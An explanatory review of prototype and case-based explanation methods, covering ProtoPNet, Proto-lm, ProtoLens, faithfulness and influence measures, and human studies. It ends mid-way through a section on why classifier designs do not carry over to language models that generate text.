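# Prototype and Case-Based Explanation for Text-Generating Language Models

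## What the question is and the terms it needs

Case-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing earlier examples similar to the current one. A prototype model does this by design. It compares each new input with learned representatives, called prototypes, and computes its answer from the similarities. Researchers developed the method mainly for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Whether it can also work for models that write text is a newer and harder question.

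A simple example of the method is ProtoPNet, a network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built in *This Looks Like That* to sort photographs of birds into 200 species. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, it can display the bird's head and wing bars next to similar ones from training photographs. The network uses the similarity of these pairs to calculate the species, and a person who doubts the answer can look at the pictures.

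Now suppose someone asks a chatbot how to tell a clay-colored sparrow from a Brewer's sparrow and gets a good paragraph in reply. That paragraph isn't based on a particular page or sentence of the training data in the same way. Training left only numerical parameters, and each passage of training text slightly changed a great many of them. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the influence of any one example as spread across the parameters rather than held in a component that someone could inspect. The user can ask the chatbot for a source, and it will often name one, but that name is also generated text and may not match anything that shaped the first answer.

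### Case-based reasoning

The underlying idea comes from case-based reasoning, an older branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by finding similar past cases and reusing or adapting their solutions. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks earlier. If the important symptoms match, he can use the earlier diagnosis and treatment to choose the new ones. They identify CYRUS as the first such program, which Janet Kolodner built at Yale in the early 1980s to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

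Aamodt and Plaza describe the process as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise, retain. The system retrieves the stored case most similar to the new problem, which requires deciding which features count (a patient's symptoms, for example, but not hair color). It reuses the old solution to propose a new one. It revises the proposal after a real-world test, a simulation or a teacher's evaluation. Then it retains whatever may help with later problems, adding the solved case to the store. The test can be slow, since a medical treatment may take months to succeed or fail. CHEF, a program that planned cooking recipes, avoided the wait by running each recipe through an internal model of cause and effect. When a recipe failed in the model, CHEF identified the cause and added steps to fix the recipe.

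For text, most of the difficulty lies in reuse. In simple classification, the system ignores differences between the old and new cases and copies the old label, which Aamodt and Plaza call "a trivial type of reuse". Where the differences matter, the system has to adapt, either by transforming the old solution directly or by replaying, under the new conditions, the method that produced it. Aamodt and Plaza regard this ability as a mark of typical case-based reasoning, and they consider a list of feature values with a class label too simple to be a typical case.

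By that standard, the bird classifier's task is easy because it only has to pick one of 200 existing answers. It also skips half the cycle, since after training it neither tests its answers nor stores new cases. But a good paragraph in reply to a new question will rarely already exist in any store. A system that writes has to combine and alter the passages it retrieves, and the more it alters them, the less a pointer to the old passages explains about the new one.

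### Training examples and prototypes

A training example is a piece of training data, such as an image, a document or a word in its context. A prototype is a learned vector (a list of numbers) meant to stand for a group of similar training examples. An input can be compared with a prototype because a neural network also turns each input into a vector, and training moves the vectors of inputs it should treat alike close together.

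Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide case-based methods into nearest-neighbor and prototype methods. A nearest-neighbor method searches the whole training set for the items closest to the new input and, in the classic version, gives the input the label that most of those items carry. A prototype method learns a smaller set of typical cases and compares the input only with them. This saves a good deal of computation and avoids explaining a result by the nearest training item, which may be a poor representative of its class.

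A learned vector need not correspond to anything real. For example, the average of several images in the network's vector space may not correspond to any realistic picture. Chen and colleagues solved this problem by moving each prototype, during training, onto the vector of the nearest training patch from the same species, so that each prototype corresponds to a real piece of a photograph. Ley and colleagues, whose prototypes serve a language model, chose instead to keep each prototype at the center of a cluster of words in context. They reason that a word in a training text has only one observed successor, although many others could have followed, so a single example would misrepresent what the prototype predicts. The examples they display are therefore neighbors of the prototype and not the prototype itself, so the link between prototype and example is looser. Some researchers also use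 "prototype" for learned vectors with no tie to training examples, and such vectors cannot support a case-based explanation.

### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can choose from, usually tens of thousands or more. At each step, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers called the backbone. The result at the last position is a vector called the hidden state, which summarizes the text for predicting the next token.

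One more matrix, the output layer, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Write $h$ for the hidden state, after the rescaling that most models apply at this point, and $W$ for the output matrix, with one row per token. The last step, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, then amounts to

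$$\ell = Wh, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The formula on the right, the softmax, makes all the probabilities positive and makes them add up to one. Take the text "The capital of Germany is" and an imaginary vocabulary of three tokens, "Berlin", "Bonn" and "Munich", with logits 5, 2 and 1. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent.

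The system then draws a token from this distribution, or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains.

The bird classifier ends in logits and a softmax too, but it makes one choice among 200 species for each photograph. A language model writing a paragraph makes a separate choice for every token, from a far longer list, and many of those choices (a comma, an "of") hardly need an example to explain them. Anyone who wants to explain generated text by examples must first decide whether to explain a token, a sentence, or the claim the sentence makes.

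### Faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the actual basis for the prediction. They argue that an explanation that convinces the judge but isn't faithful may be the worst case, because legal consequences depend on it.

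An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Asking people to rate an explanation's faithfulness does not work either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

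The main selling point of prototype models is faithfulness. Chen and colleagues stress that their network uses its explanations to classify, whereas many other methods construct an explanation afterwards for a network that never used it. That is a real advantage, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat every claim of built-in interpretability as a hypothesis to test. They point to attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier word counts in a model's computation. Some researchers had taken these weights for built-in explanations, and later experiments cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

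Faithfulness remains difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops and applies tests of faithfulness for several types of explanation, calls it "an open validation problem". Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, whose results vary with the task and the model. In one common test, called erasure, they remove the part of the input that the explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. To test explanations based on prototypes or training examples, they can similarly switch off the prototype or retrain the model without the example.

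### Influence and support

The influence of a training example is how much an output would change if the model were retrained without the example or with more weight on it. A text supports a claim if it states or implies the claim, whether or not the text had any effect on the model. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, use "contributive attribution" for finding influential sources and "corroborative attribution" for finding supporting ones. They rightly object that the research literature calls both "attribution".

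Their running example is a model that answers the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers". Suppose an astronomy club publishes a fact sheet with that figure a month after the model's training ended, and the model has no access to it. The sheet supports the answer as well as any document could, but it had no influence on the answer. It would support the answer equally well if a different model had given it.

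Influence also depends on what counts as a change. It can be measured by comparing the loss, which is a measure of how improbable the original answer is under the model, with and without a given document in training. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the content of the answers instead. If removing the document changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the model no longer makes the original claim, so the document contributed to it. An answer of "3,475,000 meters" makes the same claim in different units, so on this measure the document did not contribute, even if the loss changed considerably. The methods they surveyed measured loss.

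The gap between influence and support shows up in real models. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model for the passages behind its factual answers. Their method, which estimates influence, was better than a classical keyword search at finding passages that moved the model's prediction, but worse at finding passages that contain the fact. Many of the influential passages did state the fact, but others only reinforced the model's predictions about common names or about the type of answer that fits the question. The gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, so its size in much larger models is uncertain.

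The same distinction applies to documents that a system places in the model's prompt. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have drawn the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its parameters and then attached a document that happened to match. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases. Some papers on citation add to the confusion by using "answer faithfulness" to mean support.

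We can therefore ask whether an example offered as an explanation of generated text affected the output, and whether it helps a person judge the output. A document that supports the output helps a person judge it even if the document had no effect on it. An example that did affect the output can help without supporting it, for instance by showing that a confident answer came from a satirical article.

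### How researchers have stated the problem

Rudin and colleagues include case-based reasoning among their ten grand challenges for interpretable machine learning. The first open problem they list under it is how to extend the approach to more complex data, and their example is video. They place text among the "simple sequences" that case-based methods already handled. In that earlier work, text was the input and the output was a label, so the problem of explaining generated text did not arise.

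*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) uses automatically chosen example situations as prototypes for the actions of agents that drive simulated cars and control simulated robots. In discussing future work, Vamshi and Yang turn to language models, where the number of possible outputs grows to the size of a vocabulary. They credit Xie and colleagues with initial progress in 2023 on classifying sentences, and add that "prototype-based interpretability for open-ended generation remains largely unsolved". They make this judgment in passing, from a neighboring field, and without surveying text generation. They also made it in March 2026, before Ley and colleagues presented PRISM, a language model that Ley and colleagues describe as the first to adapt prototype networks to writing token by token.

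Researchers have proposed several kinds of answer. Some systems generate text from stored examples. Other methods trace an ordinary model's output back to its training data without changing the model. Still others build prototypes or named concepts into the model, or have it cite its sources, which may be documents in the prompt or texts from its training.

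## How prototype classifiers decide and explain

A prototype classifier changes only the last step of a neural network, which turns a vector into class scores. The earlier layers still produce that vector from the input, and they are as hard to follow as in any other network. In the last step, a person can see which prototypes were close to the vector and how much each one added to each class score.

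### Comparing whole images

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built an early network of this kind in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* and tested it on handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each image from 784 pixels to a vector of 40 numbers. The network then computes the squared distance from this vector to each of 15 prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. A matrix of learned weights combines the 15 distances into ten logits, one per digit, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

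The network weights distances rather than similarities, so the weights that matter are negative. One prototype looks like an 8 and has a weight of −20.45 toward the class "8", so the network gives an image a much lower probability of being an 8 if it is far from this prototype. One test image of a 6 was closest to the three prototypes that look like a 6, and the network gave that class a probability of 99.99 percent.

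To show the prototypes to people, Li and colleagues added a decoder, which turns a vector back into an image. Training for accuracy alone would not make the prototypes decode into recognizable digits. They therefore added two terms to the training loss, next to the usual terms for classification errors and for poor reconstruction of the images:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \|p_j - f(x_i)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \|f(x_i) - p_j\|^2$$

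Here $p_j$ is one of the $m$ prototypes and $f(x_i)$ is the encoded version of one of the $n$ training images. The term $R_1$ pulls every prototype toward some real image, and $R_2$ pulls every image toward some prototype. Li and colleagues tested both terms on a network that sorted computer-drawn cars by viewing angle. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without $R_2$, some prototypes were nearly alike, and the full set no longer covered the range of cars.

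The design reduced accuracy only slightly. The network classified 99.22 percent of the test digits correctly, against 99.23 percent for an ordinary network of similar size, and 93.5 percent of the cars against 94.2 percent. But these are easy tasks with ten or eleven classes, and one prototype was still hard to interpret. It decoded to something like a 2, yet it had larger weights toward 7 and 8 than toward 2. Li and colleagues interpret it as a prototype that the three digits share.

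### Comparing parts of images

On natural photographs the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures, as Chen and colleagues point out. Their own network, ProtoPNet, does without a decoder and compares parts of a photograph instead of the whole. Its convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, produce a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, each describing one patch of the photograph. Each of the 200 bird species owns ten prototypes, so the network compares 49 patches with 2,000 prototypes. It converts the squared distance $d^2$ between a patch and a prototype into a similarity:

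$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match scores about 9.2, and the score falls toward zero as the distance grows. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so a bird's head counts equally wherever it appears in the picture. The full grid of similarities, enlarged to the size of the photograph, gives a heat map of where the prototype matched.

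Suppose the network had to choose only between a clay-colored sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow, and each species had a single prototype, a head. In a new photograph, the closest patch lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from the clay-colored head and 4 from the Brewer's head. The similarities are

$$\log\frac{1.1}{0.1001} \approx 2.40, \qquad \log\frac{5}{4.0001} \approx 0.22$$

At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 toward its own species and −0.5 toward every other species. The clay-colored sparrow's logit is then 2.40 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 2.29, and the Brewer's sparrow's is 0.22 − 0.5 × 2.40 = −0.98. The softmax gives the clay-colored sparrow a probability of about 96 percent. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights close to zero, which would leave logits of 2.40 and 0.22 and a probability of about 90 percent.

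In the full network, a species' score is the sum of ten such similarities. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a head prototype of that species, and 4.392 between its wing and a wing prototype. A user can read the explanation like a scoring sheet with one line for each matched part.

### How training shapes the prototypes

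ProtoPNet's training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. It minimizes the classification error plus weighted amounts of two further terms, a cluster cost and a separation cost:

$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \|z - p_j\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \|z - p_j\|^2$$

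The vector $z$ ranges over the patches of training photograph $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for its species. Lowering the cluster cost brings at least one patch of every photograph close to a prototype of the right species. The separation cost has a minus sign, so lowering it pushes the patches away from the prototypes of other species. A prototype for a feature that many birds share, such as a plain dark eye, would lie close to patches from photographs of other species and raise this cost, so training favors features that tell species apart.

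The second stage, projection, is the step described earlier that moves each prototype onto a real training patch:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \|z - p_j\|$$

where $Z_j$ contains every patch from every training photograph of the prototype's species.

Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the top species' logit exceeds the runner-up's by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a large margin of at least 13.9, so the theorem doesn't cover close calls between similar species.

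Projection also doesn't establish a training photograph's influence, meaning how the network would change if it were retrained without that photograph. The displayed patch takes part in the computation, but if someone deleted its source photograph and repeated the projection, the prototype would move to the next-nearest patch. That patch may be almost the same, so the classification might barely change.

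The third stage adjusts only the weights between prototypes and species, with a penalty that pushes each prototype's weights for species other than its own to about zero. Chen and colleagues added the penalty to avoid arguments of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B", which are harder to check against a picture.

Chen and colleagues compared six versions of ProtoPNet, each built on a different standard image network, with the same networks without prototypes. Two versions gained accuracy, and the others lost at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, close to the best networks of the time, but a user would then have three sets of prototypes to read. Some prototypes represented background, such as sky or branches, and the paper describes an automatic way to remove them.

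### Prototypes for classifying text

For text, the encoder is a language model such as BERT, which reads a passage and produces a vector for each token. The other parts can stay much the same. ProSeNet (2019) brought prototypes to networks that process sequences, including text, and ProtoryNet (2023) represents a text as a path from prototype to prototype. ProtoTEx (2022), which its developers used to detect propaganda, learns how much each prototype counts for each class instead of assigning prototypes to classes.

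*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) is closer to ProtoPNet. It puts a prototype layer on top of a language model (BERT, RoBERTa or BART). An attention layer gives each token a weight, and the weighted sum of the token vectors represents the whole text. The network converts the distances between this vector and the prototypes into similarities, and a weight matrix turns these into class logits. Each class has the same number of prototypes.

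The training loss again pulls texts toward the prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from the others. Proto-lm pulls each text toward the $K$ most distant prototypes of its class, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the nearest one. A larger $K$ slightly improved accuracy, but more prototypes then shared the same nearest training text, which left fewer different examples to show. Accuracy also rose with the number of prototypes up to about 1,000, which is far more than a person would read through.

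Xie and colleagues tested Proto-lm on seven tasks, none with more than five classes. Using the large version of RoBERTa, it correctly labeled 95.8 percent of IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 95.6 percent for RoBERTa alone. Proto-lm scored 58.0 percent and RoBERTa 57.9 percent on sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, and they scored 94.6 and 94.7 percent, respectively, on deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The prototypes clearly did little harm to accuracy, but the small gains may only reflect better tuning, since most of the comparison figures come from earlier papers.

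A whole review is hard to compare with a prototype because it may praise the acting and condemn the plot. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) therefore matches each prototype with a short span of the text. It cuts the text into groups of a few words and measures how similar each group is to the prototype. It then fits bell-shaped curves to the similarities along the text and selects the curve with the most weight. The center of that curve sets the middle of the span, and its width sets the length. The system encodes the span again, compares it with the prototype, and passes the similarities for all prototypes to a logistic regression, which multiplies each one by a coefficient and adds the results.

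For one positive film review, a prototype about highly entertaining films had a similarity of 0.708 and a coefficient of 0.985, so it added about 0.70 to the score for "positive". A prototype about good acting matched the span "some great actors playing these characters" and added 0.68. A prototype about humor had a similarity of 0.549 but a coefficient of only 0.247, so it added 0.14. In a negative review, the span "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" matched a prototype of frustration with the film. Those words aren't negative by themselves, so a reader needs the rest of the review to judge the match.

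To keep the prototypes meaningful, Wei and Zhu group the training sentences into clusters and choose the 50 most central sentences of each cluster as candidates. During training, each prototype moves toward the average of its three nearest candidates. The sentences that a user sees therefore only approximate the prototype. Without this alignment, accuracy on IMDb reviews fell from 90.3 to 88.6 percent.

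The table gives the accuracies in percent that Wei and Zhu report. MPNet is the language model that ProtoLens uses as its encoder.

| Dataset | MPNet alone | ProSeNet | ProtoryNet | ProtoLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 84.6 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| Amazon product reviews | 89.9 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 93.7 |
| Yelp business reviews | 95.0 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 96.2 |
| Hotel reviews | 96.1 | 93.0 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
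| Steam game reviews | 91.3 | 83.4 | 87.6 | 93.1 |
| DBPedia (four topics) | 99.1 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Consumer complaints (four kinds) | 93.3 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 94.5 |

### What the design depends on

All these systems choose from a short list of classes, with at most 200 (the bird species). The text classifiers mostly decide between positive and negative, and Wei and Zhu reduced two datasets with more labels to four classes each. The length of the list matters because the number of prototypes grows with it. At ten prototypes per class, 200 species need 2,000 prototypes, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would need hundreds of thousands.

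Prototypes are easier to interpret when each belongs to a single class. If a prototype belongs to the clay-colored sparrow, a close match is evidence for that species, and the user needs no further information to understand it. When classes share prototypes, a match can be harder to interpret, as with the digit prototype that resembled a 2 but counted more toward 7 and 8. However, giving each class its own prototypes is wasteful, since several species may have the same type of beak and each will need a separate prototype for it. Many later image networks therefore share prototypes among classes.

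The classifier also makes only one decision per input, so a few matched parts can account for the whole output. Wei and Zhu say that ProtoLens has not been evaluated on translation or summarization, and that adapting it to such tasks "may require significant architectural changes".

Finally, people must be able to understand the examples quickly. This is easy with a wing bar and a little harder with a phrase like "the script is dull". A full-length review takes longer to read, and its similarity to another review may lie in the topic, the tone or the writing style. Xie and colleagues also note that image prototypes are usually shown by enlarging their heat map over a picture, which has no equivalent for text. The developer of a text classifier has to show the nearest training text and hope that users notice the relevant similarity.

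### Whether people see the same similarity

The explanation "this looks like that" assumes that what the network treats as similar also looks similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in both directions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using three ProtoPNet networks they trained on the bird photographs.

In the first experiment, the researchers chose a photograph in which a head prototype correctly matched the bird's head. They then searched for noise, too faint for people to notice, that would move the match elsewhere. The noise could change each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. After 40 rounds of adjustment, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before. The network still named the right species, although its explanation was now absurd.

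In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which left slight traces in the images. This can happen by accident when a dataset combines pictures from different sources. They tested the trained network on photographs of these species with and without compression. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but without compression the similarity scores dropped sharply, and accuracy dropped too. The network had learned to use the compression traces as a clue, but its explanation showed a part of one bird next to a similar part of another, which gave the user no hint of this.

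These explanations are faithful in a narrow sense, since the network did compute its answer from those similarities. But they omit *why* two patches are similar, so people assume the reason is whatever resemblance they can see. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly present individual examples, and say they do not dispute the general usefulness of prototypes. They also found that training on altered images makes the matches more robust but lowers accuracy somewhat. They worry most about fields such as medical imaging, where an absurd match is harder to spot than one between a head and a stomach.

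Studies with human participants have found a similar gap. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, includes the first human studies of ProtoPNet and of ProtoTree, a variant that arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Participants rated how similar the matched image parts looked. In the agreement task, they judged whether a prediction was right, and in the distinction task, they tried to tell the right prediction from wrong ones. The study compared the similarity ratings with ProtoPNet's own scores using a rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings correspond.

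On the scales used, a strong negative correlation would have meant that people and the network agreed. The correlations were −0.25 for the distinction task and −0.52 for the agreement task, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12). This is weak evidence of a gap between people and the network, because these p-values correspond to only about ten data points, and a correlation of −0.52 might well be significant in a larger sample.

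The results for ProtoTree are more worrying. Participants in the agreement task were right 53.6 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. In a second version, they marked the first step in the tree's reasoning that they disagreed with, and were right 52.8 percent of the time. Neither result was distinguishable from chance. Participants understood how a decision tree works, but ProtoTree's explanations did not help them recognize wrong predictions.

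*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the design of these questionnaires and proposes a method intended to avoid their problems. People differ widely when they rate a vague idea like similarity on a fine-grained scale. HIVE also assumes that each part of an explanation makes sense by itself, which isn't always true. It sorts the prototypes by class and hides the similarity scores, so participants don't see the information as the network uses it. These objections considerably weaken the comparison of similarity ratings. They affect the ProtoTree result less, because its second version required no ratings and followed the tree's own steps.

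Vamshi and Yang got a more favorable result with a simulated racing car that has one prototype situation per kind of action. Two groups of 25 people saw the same 20 scenarios and predicted on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. The car drove safely in the ten scenarios from its usual environment and failed in the other ten, which had unfamiliar roads and red obstacles. One group saw the prototypes, while the other read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations to complete the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available.

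In the familiar scenarios, the two groups gave similar ratings. In the unfamiliar ones, the group with prototypes correctly rated the car as less safe, while the other group tended to overestimate its safety. Vamshi and Yang report this in words and plots. The prototypes may have helped by showing people familiar scenes, so that they noticed when a scene looked different. But the message about millions of simulations could by itself have made the other group too confident. Every unfamiliar scenario also ended in failure, so people who distrusted all unfamiliar scenes would have scored as well as people who understood the agent.

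For text, Xie and colleagues asked crowdworkers to predict Proto-lm's decisions. Three workers saw 50 examples from each of two tasks, film-review sentiment and question answering, along with the five most similar prototypes. In a comparison of explanation methods, workers predicted 90.0 and 92.0 percent of the decisions correctly with these prototypes, and 42.3 and 48.7 percent with randomly chosen ones.

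The random prototypes are a poor baseline because both tasks have only two answers and workers did worse than chance, apparently because the prototypes misled them. LIME, a standard method that highlights important words, is a fairer comparison. Workers using it reached 87.3 and 90.3 percent, and on 50 examples a difference of that size is one or two answers. The model was also right about 95 percent of the time, so a worker could predict most of its decisions by reading the text and answering correctly. The study shows that relevant examples are better than irrelevant ones, but it provides little evidence about whether they help people notice a mistake.

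### Two gaps in the text models

In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that the explanations from Proto-lm and similar text classifiers also differ from the actual computation at two steps. All three developers of Proto-lm co-wrote the paper. ProtoPNet avoids this problem.

Proto-lm and ProtoTEx display the prototypes closest to the input as the most influential ones. But a prototype's contribution to a class is its similarity to the input multiplied by its weight for that class, so the closest prototype may not contribute the most. Suppose one prototype has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, and another has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 2. The first contributes 0.45 and the second 1.2, yet the user would see the first. Negative weights worsen the problem, since a class can then win mainly because the input does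 not resemble certain prototypes.

The other step is choosing the text that represents a prototype. Proto-lm displays the training text nearest to the prototype, as ProtoPNet displays the nearest patch, but it never moves the prototype onto that text's vector, so the network computes with a different vector from that of the text the user reads. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between the two vectors for every prototype in Proto-lm and ProtoTEx on two datasets, and it was never zero. It is less clear whether a small distance misleads anyone, since the nearby text may still describe the prototype well. Koulogeorge and colleagues treat any distance as a failure of faithfulness, in line with the strict standard that Chen and colleagues set with projection.

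This also undermines Xie and colleagues' evidence for Proto-lm's faithfulness. Using a form of erasure, they found that switching off the prototypes most similar to an input made the model less confident, whereas switching off the least similar ones made little difference. The test shows that the prototypes affect the output, but not that the displayed training texts do, because those texts were not part of it.

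The proposed repair, called Faithful Alignment, has two parts. Faithful Retrieval ranks the prototypes by their similarity multiplied by their weight for the predicted class, and removes negative weights so that each contribution counts in favor of a class. After training, Faithful Projection moves each prototype onto the vector of its nearest training text, as ProtoPNet does with patches.

The repair's effect on performance depends on the system. Proto-lm gained an average of 0.72 percentage points across several language models and five tasks, although more than half of that came from one large gain on a set of cancer-research abstracts. ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses from clinical notes, gained 0.64 points. ProtoTEx lost an average of 2.94 points. Its largest drop was from 77.6 to 63.1 percent accuracy, on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. ProtoTEx probably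 lost accuracy because it had learned its weights without assigned classes and relied more on negative weights, which the repair removes.

After the repair, the displayed text corresponds to a vector used in the computation, and the ranking reflects that vector's contribution. The similarity score remains unexplained. Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge that the system still depends on a language model whose inner workings are opaque, so a text could match a prototype because of its length or punctuation, much as the bird photographs matched because of their compression.

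### The state of the field

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers from 2019 to 2025 on models that compare parts of an input with prototypes. Of these, 42 concern images and only 2 concern text. The survey understates the work on text because it covers selected venues and leaves out the conference where ProtoLens appeared. Even so, there is more research on images than on text, and most of what researchers know about the method comes from classifying images. The number of papers per year grew until 2023 and has fallen since. Elhadri and colleagues attribute the decline partly to their search method and perhaps to the difficulty of the open problems.

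The main problem they identify is the number and quality of the prototypes. Fewer prototypes are easier to read, but a larger set captures more of what matters, and no one knows how to find the right number. Prototypes may represent background, duplicate each other or mix several features. One network for skin lesions learned a prototype for the colored patches that appeared only in photographs of benign cases. A person could see this mistake by looking at the prototype, but a mistake based on traces of compression is harder to see. Training the same network twice can also produce different prototypes, and so different explanations for the same input.

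Researchers do not agree on what a prototype should be for text. In vision, they can point to a part that people have a name for, such as a feather or a beak. The survey cites a proposal from linguistics that a prototypical sentence should be affirmative, declarative, and in the active voice. The classifiers described above impose no such rule, and their prototypes range from a phrase to a whole review.

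Elhadri and colleagues conclude that these models have not become a competitive alternative to explaining ordinary networks afterwards. They are often less accurate and slower, they need more tuning during training, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of their explanations. Tests with domain experts on real tasks would be the most informative, but they are rare because they are expensive.

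In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) leave a large language model unchanged and train a separate prototype classifier, ProtoSurE, to imitate the labels the language model assigns to texts. ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and compares each one with prototypes. In their example, a hotel review includes a sentence about a spotless room, which matches a cleanliness prototype with a similarity of 0.92. That similarity, multiplied by a weight of 0.95, adds 0.87 to the score for "positive". Sentences about service and breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45.

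ProtoSurE agreed with the language models on 89.6 percent of texts on average, ranging from about 70 to 99 percent across combinations of model and dataset. When they disagree, the prototypes explain an answer that the language model did not give, and even when they agree, the language model may have reached its answer differently. To address this second problem, Wei and colleagues removed the sentences that ProtoSurE marked as important. The language model's confidence fell more than when they removed the sentences that four other methods had picked, which is good evidence that ProtoSurE finds the sentences that matter. But the prototypes exist only in ProtoSurE's imitation of the language model, so the test cannot show that the language model compared the hotel review with anything like them.

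## Why the classifier design does not carry over to text generation

Choosing the next token is formally a classification problem in which each token in the vocabulary is a class. The most direct way to explain generated text by examples is therefore to put ProtoPNet's last step on top of a language model's backbone and run it at every position. Ley and Adebayo (2025) considered this design in *PRISM* and rejected it because it would need too many computational resources. This is a real obstacle, but it is the easiest one to remove.

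### Size

ProtoPNet has one weight for every pair of prototype and class. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, that makes 400,000 weights, a tiny number for a neural network. The vocabulary of GPT-2, which many research models still use, has 50,257 tokens. With 16,384 prototypes, the number that Ley and colleagues chose for their largest models, the matrix would need

$$16{,}384 \times 50{,}257 \approx 823 \text{ million weights.}$$

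Those models have about 1.56 billion parameters without prototypes, so the matrix would increase their size by about half. The 16,384 prototypes themselves, stored as vectors of length 1,600, would add only about 26 million numbers.

Even 16,384 prototypes provide only one for every three tokens in the vocabulary. At ProtoPNet's rate of ten per class, the matrix would need about 25 billion weights. Training also slows down. In small experiments on children's stories, Ley and Adebayo found that a model with a ProtoPNet-style output layer took up to three times as long to reach the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text.

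These problems are all computational. PRISM avoids the large matrix by passing its prototype vectors through the ordinary output layer. A developer could also delete the weights that ProtoPNet's training pushes toward zero, leaving each prototype with a single weight, for its own class. This would work well for classifying birds, but in text generation it would tie each prototype to a single token, which causes a harder problem.

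### Labels

A photograph of a clay-colored sparrow has one right label, but most texts could continue in several ways. In a story Ley and colleagues use as an example, Timmy learns that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little", and their model gives high probabilities to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience".

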